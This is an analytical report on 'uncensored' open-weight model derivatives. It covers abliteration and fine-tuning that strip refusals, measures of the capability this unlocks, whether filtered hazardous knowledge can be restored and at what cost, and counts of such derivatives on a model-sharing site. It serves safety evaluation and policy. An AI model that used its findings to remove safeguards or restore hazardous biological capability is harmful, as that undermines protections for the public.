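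| 3B | Abliteration | 3% | 85% | 66% | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 8B | Abliteration | 0% | 98% | 74% | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 70B (version 3.3) | Abliteration | 18% | 99% | 82% | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 405B | Fine-tuning | 3% | 80% | 85% | 0.65 | 0.62 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models grow, but in this table it peaks at 8 billion parameters. The gap is smaller at 70B because the original model already complied with 18% of the requests, which left less refusal to remove. The 405B figure comes from fine-tuning, which raised compliance less, because the researchers could not produce a good abliterated copy of that model. Effective dangerous capability after abliteration still rises steadily, from 0.38 at 1B to 0.81 at 70B.

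A small safety gap can therefore come from a permissive original, so it doesn't show that the release is safe. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models show this more clearly, because the originals complied with 20% to 75% of the biological requests. The smallest had a negative gap, complying with 74% before fine-tuning and 51% afterward, and its accuracy fell too. E after removal is the measure of what a release makes available, and the gap is how much of that capability a test of the original would miss.

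### Does removing refusals damage a model?

A model can keep its multiple-choice accuracy and still get worse at writing its own answers. Dombrowski and colleagues also asked each model 100 harmless trivia questions and had Claude 3.5 Haiku rate the replies. Fine-tuning on harmful examples typically lowered the ratings by 10 to 30 percentage points, although accuracy on WMDP barely changed. Larger models lost less, and the 405B model's ratings fell by only 5 points. Abliteration hardly changed the ratings of the Llama models. An abliterated 8B copy complied more often than a fine-tuned one and gave better answers.

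Some copies become compliant by accident and remain capable. When Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned the 8B model on harmless conversations, many of which contained explicit refusals, its compliance with biological requests rose from about zero to as much as 86%, while its accuracy on the biology questions stayed the same.

In most other tests, abliterated models keep their general knowledge. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports scores on 1,000 general-knowledge questions for six models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. Removing the refusal direction changed five of the scores by less than 1 percentage point and lowered the sixth by 2.1 points.

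Abliteration preserves mathematical ability less reliably. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) found that changes in scores on school-level word problems ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8, depending on the model and the method. A tester can't assume from abliterated models' good average results that a particular derivative has kept the original's ability to solve multi-step problems.

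### What the formula leaves out

Effective dangerous capability is only an estimate, because the questions used to measure accuracy are benign. A model might know the textbook science behind a weapon but do badly on the practical questions an attacker would ask. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure would then be too high.

Multiplying also assumes that a model is equally likely to know the answer whether or not it complies. Suppose both percentages for the abliterated 1B model described the same questions, so that it knew 56% of the answers and complied with 67% of the requests. The formula gives 0.38, but the share it answered correctly could be as low as 23%, if it refused only questions it could have answered, or as high as 56%, if it refused only questions it could not.

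The assumption matters much less for a copy that rarely refuses. The abliterated 8B model has 74% accuracy and 98% compliance, so the true figure must lie between 72% and 74%. For a thoroughly altered copy, the main doubt is whether the benign questions are a good substitute for dangerous ones.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the independence assumption. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B were given WMDP questions both with four answer options and as open questions. Llama refused about 10% of the open questions, and Qwen about 1%. When given the options and told to reply with a single letter, both models almost never refused. Their accuracy on the questions they had refused in open form was about the same as on the rest. On this test, refusal was a poor indicator of whether a model knew the answer.

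The same experiment shows why a multiple-choice score does not measure refusal. The instruction to give only a letter stopped Llama's refusals more than the options did. Epifantsev and colleagues took 154 questions that Llama usually refused when they were open-ended but answered correctly when given options. They estimated refusal from the probability that the reply would begin with "I", the first word of nearly all of Llama's refusals and very few of its other replies. With the question and options alone, that probability was about 0.5. When they added the instruction, it fell to about 0.05, and the probability of the correct letter rose to about 0.75.

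Epifantsev and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the network. When they disabled ten components that push Llama toward an answer letter, the correct letter became less likely and the probability of a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. Disabling ten random components from the same layers had little effect. This supports their explanation that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but the effect was small and did not appear in Qwen. Both models are small by current standards.

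An original model and its derivative can therefore get nearly the same WMDP score and still behave very differently when asked an open question. Matching scores show that the derivative kept the knowledge, but not that the original would share it or that the derivative would use it well in a longer task.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI made altered versions of its larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to see how dangerous the release could be. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that one version refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and kept its scores on general tests such as graduate-level science questions. OpenAI then trained another version to be as capable as possible in biology.

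The versions differed most clearly on a test of long written answers about biological threats. The version with its safeguards intact scored 0.0 because it refused the questions, while the version that OpenAI had trained for biology scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

Compliance made the altered model's knowledge of threats accessible but did not make it an expert at troubleshooting experiments. On a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, it still scored below the expert baseline of 54%, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for this skill. The original model rarely refused the test's benign questions, so refusals could not have been hiding much ability.

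Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding web browsing. The cybersecurity results fit that explanation. The original model never refused OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, and browsing seldom helped with them. Further training improved performance only slightly, if at all, and no version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

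OpenAI's test goes well beyond what most publishers of derivatives do. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialized data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. A typical uncensored copy has lost its refusals but has had no extra training in biology, so it will probably be less capable than OpenAI's biology version. That version's scores are not a firm upper limit, though. Wallace and colleagues note that their training data was limited and that better software around the model might have raised the scores.

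Overall, the altered gpt-oss performed slightly below OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below its threshold for high biological risk. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a little to the biological capabilities already available from other open models, although it had not altered those models in the same way.

### Open models since gpt-oss

These results describe models that are now old. The toolkit study used Llama models that Meta released in 2024, and OpenAI compared gpt-oss with open models released between May and July 2025. A derivative of a recent release starts from a much more capable model.

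Reflection AI published its *Beam Model Technical Report* in November 2026 with its first open-weight model. The report compares 13 open models, including gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It includes newer versions of the tests that the nonprofit SecureBio had helped run on gpt-oss.

One test covers laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider potential weapons. All 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%, above the expert reference of 31%. gpt-oss was one of the 13, so it trailed the best model by at most 13 points. On a virology test, GLM-5.2 scored 56.4% and human experts scored 21.1%. It is no longer unusual for an open model to beat experts at answering questions of this kind.

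Chemistry scores on WMDP have risen less. Llama 3.1 405B answered 73% of the chemistry questions correctly in the toolkit study, and the models in Reflection AI's comparison scored between 58.6% and 78.2%. Both groups took the most likely letter as the answer, so the models could not reason first. This may understate progress in newer models, which often reason at length before they reply. Reflection AI also cautions that a forced choice does not show whether a model would give hazardous help in conversation.

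Refusals had little effect on most of these capability scores. On a test of advanced biology with written answers, Reflection AI's Beam had the second-highest refusal rate of the 13 models, at only 4.9%. Leaving out those refusals raised its accuracy from 37.9% to 39.8%. But on 398 requests that SecureBio designated high-risk, Beam refused 64.6% of the time and gpt-oss 61.3%. An altered copy of either model would therefore score only slightly higher on the capability test but could answer many more of the high-risk requests. For those requests, the comparison measured only whether models refused, not whether their answers were correct.

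Even an expert-level score does not show that a model would help a beginner much. Reflection AI gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to plan how to recreate a dangerous virus in a laboratory, with help from either Beam or Kimi K3. A specialist graded the written plans, and nobody did any laboratory work. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The Kimi group's average was higher, 6.6 against 0.4, but one participant's score of 56 made up about 85% of that group's total.

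The trial had too few participants to establish which model helps more. It also did not test derivatives, so refusals may have lowered some scores. A similar trial with a derivative would show more directly whether removing refusals gives a beginner useful help.

### Side effects on other behavior

Removing refusals can also change how a model behaves when there is nothing to refuse. Fafuła (2026) tested this in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* with 21,600 decisions about shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange. A Google Gemma model, an Alibaba Qwen model and an abliterated copy of each read the same analysts' notes and predicted whether a share would rise or fall. Each model judged 60 companies over 18 weeks, five times per company per week. Short-term share prices are so hard to predict that a consistent difference between the models was more likely to reflect bias than skill.

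The abliterated Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than its original, and the abliterated Qwen model 7.4 points more often. Neither original had refused any decisions, so the difference did not come from answers the originals had refused to give. The rising market did not explain it either, since each copy received the same evidence as its original and was also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell.

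The Qwen copy's stated confidence rose by an average of 0.109 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the Gemma copy's fell by 0.008. Both copies wrote longer criticisms of their own decisions but used fewer words that expressed uncertainty. The original Qwen model nearly always chose a time horizon of one week, but its copy did so about 55% of the time.

General damage to the models is unlikely to explain the added optimism, because the Qwen copy followed the formatting instructions as well as its original did, and the Gemma copy was only slightly worse. None of the four models showed any skill at predicting the market, so the optimism did not make the copies better investors.

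It is uncertain how far these results apply to other tasks, because Fafuła used one task in one language and both altered models came from the same publisher. The extra optimism could reflect a broader tendency to agree or sound positive, which a test about shares can't distinguish from financial optimism. An overly optimistic model might also endorse a plan that would fail when someone seeks dangerous help, but the study didn't test that.

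Work on other tasks has also found side effects, some of them useful. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports that abliteration changed general test scores by at most 1 point but lowered a truthfulness score by 7.1 points. Arditi and colleagues found a similar pattern. Yet the abliterated copy was better at summarizing criminal cases. The study flagged 3.7% of its summaries for softening or leaving out details of the offense, compared with 12.3% of the original's.

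In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers planted concepts in the internal activity of five models and asked the models whether they noticed anything. Partly suppressing the refusal direction made all five better at distinguishing trials with a planted concept from trials without one. Each model's largest improvement was between about 15 and 58 percentage points. Suppressing a random direction of the same size generally brought no improvement.

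A derivative is therefore a somewhat different model, even apart from its refusals. Its knowledge of biology and chemistry will usually be close to the original's, but its mathematical ability, truthfulness and judgment may not be, and the only way to find out is to test the derivative itself.

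## Do some releases keep their safeguards better than others?

Releases lose their refusals roughly equally, although altered copies differ in how many they keep. Releases whose developers kept hazardous material out of the training data retain more of their safeguards, because removing a model's refusals doesn't supply knowledge it never acquired. This difference is a reason for testers to consider permissiveness as well as capability when ranking altered models.

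### Two safeguards, two factors

Effective dangerous capability (E) has two factors. Refusal training lowers the compliance rate, and filtering the training data lowers accuracy on hazard-related questions. The table shows three invented releases that would be equally capable without safeguards. Accuracy is corrected for guessing, and compliance is assumed to rise to 95% when refusals are removed.

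| Safeguard | Accuracy | Compliance as released | E as released | E without refusals | E without refusals, after retraining on the missing material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 0.80 | 5% | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Data filtering | 0.10 | 95% | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.76 |
| Both | 0.10 | 5% | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.76 |

A compliance test of the original releases would rank the one with only filtering as by far the least safe. But once someone removes the refusals, the release with only refusal training has eight times as much dangerous capability as the one with only filtering. The last column assumes that someone fully restores the missing knowledge, and most research on filtering studies how hard that is.

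Filtering training data seems to limit what a model knows without making it less willing to help. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) discuss two other teams that filtered out toxic or generally harmful text. After safety training, their models were sometimes easier to attack with prompts than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that a model needs no precise knowledge to be offensive or attempt a harmful request, whereas scientific facts come from a small set of documents that a filter can catch. This hypothesis fits both sets of results.

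### How durable is refusal training?

Residual refusal is the share of harmful requests that a model still refuses after an attempt to remove its refusals. It varies, including among the abliterated Llama models that Dombrowski and colleagues tested. But each figure describes only one attempt to remove a release's refusals. If one copy of a release still refuses 30% of requests and another refuses 2%, anyone can download the second, so the lowest figure matters more than the average.

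*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer releases. The newer models were not consistently harder to alter, and results varied by pair and test set.

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive changes to the model, an approach called tamper-resistant training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) applied it to refusals and to knowledge about weapons, and presented its method as the first to withstand the demanding attacks it considered. Two other teams then tested the method and, according to O'Brien and colleagues, found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly, made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

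Xiangyu Qi, who led the 2023 work on undoing safeguards by fine-tuning, also led one of these later tests, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Qi and colleagues showed that small changes to an attack could make an apparently durable safeguard fail, and warned that such evaluations can easily mislead people about how durable a safeguard is.

Claims of durability are easy to overstate because a failed attack proves only that this particular attack failed. Suppose that each variation of an attack has an independent 5% chance of working. A researcher who tries 20 variations has a 36% chance of seeing all of them fail, and might report that the safeguard held. An attacker needs only one variation to work, and one who tries 100 has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

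Papers that propose defenses against tampering often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, each a small update to the model's weights. In independent tests, the best defenses withstood only several hundred steps, according to earlier research cited in *TamperBench* (2026). *TamperBench* attributes part of the confusion about how well defenses work to researchers' use of different attacks and measures. It tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering in a single framework, so the defenses' inventors don't choose the attacks, but the results cover only those nine kinds.

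Fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can also reverse unlearning, according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues. The update describes safeguards for open-weight models as immature overall, but cites evidence that filtering the training data is more robust.

### Filtering a language model's training data

Much of that evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. One learned from unfiltered text, and the others from versions of that text without documents related to biological threats. All had the same architecture and amount of training, so any large difference in their knowledge probably came from the filter.

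The filter flagged documents that contained at least two specialist terms from a set list. The stricter version removed every flagged document. This cut about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training, including much harmless science. In the other version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase and put the harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

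The usual test of this effect can overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest answer to each WMDP biology question scores 46%. The standard correction for guessing assumes a score of 25% by chance, so it would turn that 46% into an apparent knowledge score of 0.28. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they scored each possible answer separately, so that a model could not compare the options.

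The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test, and they did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions. Their performance on general tests outside biology did not appear to drop.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biology papers related to biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times as much as the post-training defenses in the comparison. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid the strongest of those defenses. The effects of filtering may therefore survive the routine, harmless fine-tuning that can accidentally weaken refusals.

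Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filter would take less than $100 of computing. They treat the 10,000 steps as enough to recover the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues stress that the models were still resistant at that point. If the models had not fully recovered by then, the cost would be higher.

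The estimate also assumes that the attacker already has suitable text. WMDP's developers reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and O'Brien and colleagues expect hazardous material to be harder to assemble than WMDP's fairly harmless substitute. Data could therefore cost far more than computing, but nobody had measured how much data an attacker would need.

Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and tested models with and without a research abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. This may add little danger when one document contains the answer, since a person who finds the document can read it. The experiment did not test whether a model could combine many scattered sources, a task where its help might be more useful.

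These models were small and had not been trained to follow instructions or to refuse, so the experiment isolates the effect on knowledge but doesn't show how a filtered chatbot would behave. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline, while useful abilities remained. Filtering can thus reduce hazardous knowledge without eliminating it.

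### Filtering biological models

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, rather than from ordinary text. Scientists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will change a protein. These models are not chatbots and have no refusals to remove, so they can be compared only on accuracy, not on compliance.

Few specialized biological models have any safeguards. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found them in 1.4% of the notable biological models that are not language models, compared with 95% of frontier language models. Filtering pretraining data is one of the more common safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights.

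Maiwald and colleagues, from the institute and its partners, tested whether that trust in filtering is justified. They trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the available proteins and others on data that left out certain groups. These groups ranged from the proteins of human-infecting viruses to all viral proteins and their close relatives.

As the models grew from the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered ones became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Models trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), so filtering reduced viral capability more in larger models. On other proteins, they improved 99% as much as the unfiltered models.

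That protection was uneven. In the largest model, the family of viruses that the unfiltered models predicted best accounted for about 78% of the measured loss in predicting viral sequences. For some other families, filtering hardly changed predictions of the effects of mutations, so a good average could hide families that the filter barely covers.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. Computing for the largest model cost between $47 and $79. Performance fell slightly on other proteins, but by much less than it improved on viral ones. Public databases already hold most of the relevant sequences, so an attacker would not face the data costs that might protect a filtered language model.

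The computation needed to restore sequence prediction rose roughly 30- to 80-fold as model size rose 20-fold, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters. If that trend continued, restoring a model 100 times larger than the largest one tested would cost between $10,000 and $70,000, enough to deter a hobbyist but not a well-funded group. This estimate is a rough extrapolation from a few sizes of one kind of model, and Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once.

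The result also gives some support to controlling access to data, because the models relied on examples from a particular virus family and did not readily infer its patterns from other families. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest combining filtering with limits on access to models or sensitive data.

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) had already tested a filter that a developer used in practice. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, had left viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data. The researchers tested Evo 2 with BioRiskEval, their framework for measuring how well a model predicts viral sequences, the effects of mutations and the severity of infections.

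Less than an hour of fine-tuning on one high-end chip brought Evo 2's predictions for some excluded viruses to the level it had reached on harmless sequences. This worked for viruses closely related to those in the new training data. For more distant relatives, longer fine-tuning helped much less or made no significant difference.

Evo 2's predictions of mutation effects initially had a correlation of 0.034 with laboratory results, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. About 29 hours of computing on one chip raised this to 0.164, close to the score of ESM-2, a protein model trained without such a filter.

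Wei and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to Evo 2's internal activity, leaving Evo 2's weights unchanged. The fitted model reached a correlation of 0.159. They conclude that Evo 2 had learned some of the relevant knowledge despite the filter.

These results are less dramatic in light of two comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with no specific training on genomes, achieved about two-thirds of Evo 2's score by the same statistical method, so much of Evo 2's score may have come from the laboratory results that the researchers supplied rather than from its own knowledge of viruses. ESM-2 is also a weak baseline, since Maiwald and colleagues note that it does relatively poorly on viral proteins. Nobody trained an unfiltered Evo 2, so the experiment can't show how much capability the filter originally removed. Maiwald and colleagues tested this more directly with matched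 models, but of a different kind.

Scale AI, which took part in BioRiskEval, says a correlation of about 0.2 is far too low for reliable misuse. Recovering a filtered ability therefore does not necessarily make a model dangerous. GovAI, a research organization, judges in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that filtering slows or deters attackers rather than blocking them, which fits all three experiments.

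### Comparing releases for durability

A fair comparison would give every release the same budget for removing its safeguards, then measure compliance, accuracy and the quality of ordinary answers. It would repeat this at several budgets, because two filtered releases might look equally safe after $10 of fine-tuning and very different after $100. Releases that rely on refusal training alone may differ little except in capability, even at the lowest budget.

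Such a comparison would be most informative about the altered copies that people usually publish. An uncensored copy of a release with well-filtered training data should contain about as little hazardous knowledge as the original, so its accuracy score already reflects the filtering. Testing ordinary copies would reveal little about the risk from a group willing to collect hazardous data and retrain the model.

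An outside tester also can't tell from a low accuracy score alone whether filtering worked or the model's training in biology was weak. Distinguishing the two requires details of the filtering or an unfiltered version of the same model. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed developers' public statements in 2025 and found that several developers mentioned filtering, but none explained precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result.

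Current evidence also could not support a ranking of the most capable open-weight releases. None of the models in the three filtering experiments has more than about 7 billion parameters. If a large release kept its safeguards through every attack in a comparison, testers would know only that removing them takes more skill, data or money than the testers had used.

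## How many derivatives exist, how soon do they appear and how widely are they downloaded?

Between January 2024 and March 2026, publishers posted about 3,500 newly altered models on the largest model-sharing site, along with more than 8,000 compressed copies. Derivatives have tens of millions of recorded downloads, but one popular original release can have about as many. A derivative can appear within a day of the original, though nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

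### Three censuses of one site

Three studies count the derivatives on this site, called the main host here. In the simplest, *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj searched the names, tags and descriptions of models for words such as "uncensored", "jailbreak", "unsafe" and "roleplay". After excluding models that do not generate text, Sokhansanj counted 8,608 repositories (pages where publishers store a model's files) from 1,303 accounts as of September 9, 2025. The host gave download figures for all but 837 of the repositories, and those figures totaled 43.1 million downloads.

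Keyword searches miss uncensored models that have no obvious label. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of cybercrime, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore mapped how models and training datasets derive from one another, and trained a program to infer from these links which models lacked safeguards. If someone had fine-tuned an uncensored model on a dataset of toxic text, the program could class the result as uncensored whatever its name. By July 2025 it had classed 11,598 of 17,104 candidates as uncensored. These models averaged 15,461 downloads, which implies a total of about 179 million.

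The third census, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* by the AI security company 10a Labs (2026), covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The company searched for 55 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific publishers had posted. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 results. This census separates new derivatives, which the publisher altered, from redistributions, which are compressed copies of already altered models.

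| Census | Period | What it counted | Models | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | To September 2025 | Text-generating models that match a keyword | 8,608 | 43.1 million |
| Lin and colleagues | March 2022 to July 2025 | Models without adequate safeguards, altered or not | 11,598 | About 179 million |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Models altered to remove safeguards, and copies of them | 3,471 new derivatives, 8,164 redistributions, 547 merges | Not reported |

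Estimates differ most on downloads, mostly because studies define the models they count differently. Lin and colleagues counted any model that lacks proper safeguards, including models that never had any. The ten most downloaded models on their list account for about 85 million of the 179 million downloads. Seven of those ten are original releases from Mistral or the research group EleutherAI, so they are not derivatives in the sense used here. These seven account for about 73 million downloads, including nearly 20 million for the most downloaded model on the list, a pretrained model from Mistral.

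Without those seven, the total falls to about 107 million, still more than twice Sokhansanj's figure. Other unaltered models further down the list may explain part of the remaining difference. Lin and colleagues also found about 3,000 more models than Sokhansanj did.

Each method also produces errors. When Lin and colleagues tested plain keyword matching on 2,436 models they had already labeled, it classified about 74% correctly, compared with about 99% for their own program. 10a Labs discarded 30% of its search results as false positives. If the same share of Sokhansanj's repositories were false positives, about 6,000 would remain. However, the two studies used different search terms, and Sokhansanj's broad ones, such as "roleplay", could have brought in a larger share of false positives. 10a Labs did not have a person check GPT-5's sorting, so the error rate of its census is unknown.

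Lin and colleagues also tested a sample of 84 models they had classed as uncensored, giving each one 55 harmful requests. These models answered 69% of the requests on average, while 22 models classed as censored answered 23%. The researchers identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can miss refusals that are worded differently.

The censuses differ less in the share of models that are compressed copies, which is about two-thirds in 10a Labs's count and three-quarters in Lin and colleagues' count. Excluding these copies leaves roughly 3,000 to 4,000 models in each count. This smaller number is more useful to a tester, because compression seems to change compliance little. In Lin and colleagues' sample, compressed copies answered 68% of the harmful requests, compared with 72% for the models they came from.

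The figure of 3,471 is a count of repositories, and several can hold altered versions of the same original release. It leaves out everything from before 2024, private copies, and models that publishers posted only on other sites.

Derivatives are a tiny share of the models on the host. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found 2,669,509 public model repositories there on February 28, 2026. The 12,182 models in 10a Labs's census, including copies, are less than 0.5% of that total.

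More recent counts rely on publishers' own tags and give lower totals. According to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), the host listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in the newsletter *Transformer* in November that more than 6,500 models had carried one of three tags for removed safeguards in July. The July figure is about 500 higher but covers more tags, so the difference doesn't measure two months' growth. Both counts cover models a visitor could find by searching for them openly, so they are closer to a minimum than to a full census.

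### Which releases people alter

Most derivatives come from small models that run on ordinary computers. 10a Labs found that 41% of its entries had 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, and Sokhansanj's collection also centered on models of about this size. Far fewer people have the hardware to run the largest open-weight models.

In 10a Labs's census, the share of entries based on Chinese models rose from 1% in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025. It has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Alibaba's Qwen models make up 80% of the Chinese entries, and Meta's Llama models make up 52% of the Western ones.

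10a Labs attributes the shift to the wide use of Qwen rather than to a preference for Chinese models. The number of derivatives of a release therefore reflects its popularity more than how easily its safeguards can be removed. Sokhansanj, by contrast, suggests that the safeguards of Microsoft's Phi models may be harder to remove, because Phi's share of derivatives fell from 3.5% to 1.4% after March 2025. A loss of interest in Phi would produce the same decline.

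### How soon after a release?

The claim that derivatives appear within days rests on individual cases. The best-documented case is that of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. According to a timeline from the software company Engenious, Alibaba published the weights on Friday, August 14, 2026. An unrelated publisher posted an abliterated copy on Saturday, and a version in a format for home computers followed on Sunday. By Monday, the first copy had 4,285 downloads, and someone had begun distributing jailbreak prompts for the original model.

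In a second case, Gizmodo reported in September 2026 that a startup was offering an altered version of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released the month before. Other people may have published altered copies sooner, so this case gives only an upper limit on how long the first one took to appear.

The Qwen derivative appeared within a day, but it is a poor guide to the typical delay because Engenious wrote about it for its speed and Qwen models are among the most frequently altered. The first derivative of a less popular model might take months to appear, or never appear. Very large models may also take longer because altering them requires more expensive hardware.

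Some indirect evidence suggests that derivatives appear soon after a model's release. Sokhansanj noticed that the number of new derivatives tended to jump after major releases, which would be consistent with publishers routinely altering each new model. Automation has also removed much of the work, and NPR reports that abliterating a model can now take as little as a few minutes. Derivatives of a popular, moderately sized model will probably appear within days.

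10a Labs recorded the publication date of every repository in its census, so researchers could use existing data to measure the delay between a model's release and its first derivative. They could list all the open-weight releases of a given year, find the first derivative of each, and report the median delay and the share of releases that had none. Starting from the full list would avoid the bias of studying only famous cases.

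### Faster production since late 2025

A census from 2025 understates the current supply of derivatives. Growth appeared to be slowing when Sokhansanj collected data in September of that year, and Sokhansanj linked this to a lack of notable new releases. Two months later, growth accelerated sharply. 10a Labs counted about 89 new derivatives a month in the 22 months before a tool for automatic abliteration came into use, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

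The tool led more people to produce derivatives, and the number of accounts that had published at least one rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. About 49% of the tool's users stopped after a single model, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning.

Automation may not explain the whole increase. 10a Labs traced 54% of the new derivatives in early 2026 to the tool. At 338 new derivatives a month, that would leave about 155 a month from other or unknown methods, compared with an earlier total of 89 a month. The tool may also have produced some of these, since 21% of all the new derivatives in the census carried no sign of how their publishers had made them. The figure of 89 is also an average over nearly two years, so the rate just before the tool arrived could have been higher.

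### What a download count measures

The main host measures downloads by counting requests for files. *Models Download Stats*, its guide to the figures, explains that a repository may contain many files, so the host counts requests for only certain ones to avoid recording a single download several times. *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a discussion on its user forum, points out that the count also includes requests for information about a file that don't download it. Users there had also seen all-time totals fall, possibly because the host revises them.

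These figures don't measure how many people have a model. The host states in *Publisher Analytics* that it does not filter out repeat downloads by the same user. Sokhansanj notes that a person who runs a model on a new device or a fresh cloud machine will often download it again. Organizations on the host's most expensive plan can pay for detailed logs of requests for their own models, but outside researchers have only the public totals.

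Download counts don't measure how many people use a model. A programmer whose system starts 50 new cloud machines a day and downloads a model to each would add 1,500 downloads in 30 days, while a company that downloads the same model once and lets 10,000 customers use it online would add only one download.

The host's figures leave out people who use uncensored models through online services. This second kind of error has grown since October 2025, when Sokhansanj found that such services rarely offered these models. In July 2026, a company that runs models for paying customers listed 781 uncensored models in its catalog. The altered GLM-5.3 is also a commercial product.

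In some cases, download counts already missed substantial use. Lin and colleagues describe an erotic role-play application with more than 14,000 active users that relied partly on two compressed derivatives. The host's counters could not show how many people used each downloaded copy.

Download totals are still useful for comparing demand for derivatives with demand for ordinary models. Sokhansanj's census counted 43.1 million downloads across thousands of derivatives. At about the same time, one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Repeat downloads inflate both figures, perhaps by different amounts, but derivatives as a group were clearly not replacing original releases.

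A few derivatives account for much of the demand. In June 2026, the host's listing showed 437,000 downloads for one altered copy of a small Google model. Others on the same page had about 62,000 and 5,000. In Lin and colleagues' census, fewer than 8% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads, so the large majority fell below the average of 15,461.

Downloads are also concentrated among publishers. In Sokhansanj's data, the top five accounts served 60.6% of tracked downloads, the top ten served 76.8% and the top 20 served 85.8%. A sample drawn from a few publishers can therefore cover most of the recorded downloads. The study's abstract attributes the 60% to the top 5% of providers, which would be about 65 accounts, but the detailed results show that it was five accounts. 10a Labs repeats the abstract's error and applies the figure to the number of models instead of downloads.

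### Why removing one page does not remove the model

Once other accounts have copied a derivative, it stays available even if its maker or the host deletes the original page. 10a Labs found 8,164 redistributions of 3,471 new derivatives, an average of 2.4 each. Only 24% of the accounts that altered models also redistributed them, so the copies usually belong to someone other than the maker.

One account's 192 derivatives led to about 1,800 redistributions, more than nine each, while derivatives from all other accounts average about 1.9. If a derivative has no copies, deleting its page would remove the model from the host, but 10a Labs does not report how many derivatives this applies to.

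Commercial models spread in the same way. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned a derivative for its own paid service. Volunteers then redistributed it 73 times, in several formats.

Many people alter models, but a handful of accounts do most of the redistribution. Three of them made 52% of the compressed copies, and one runs a public system where users request particular models. Action against such accounts would affect more copies than action against the same number of people who alter models.

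One of the three redistributors, with 936 redistributions, disappeared from the host after 10a Labs collected its data. The company says that copies of those models persist elsewhere but gives no count. A second crawl could establish how many of the 936 were the only compressed version of a model, which would directly test how much removing a large redistributor achieves.

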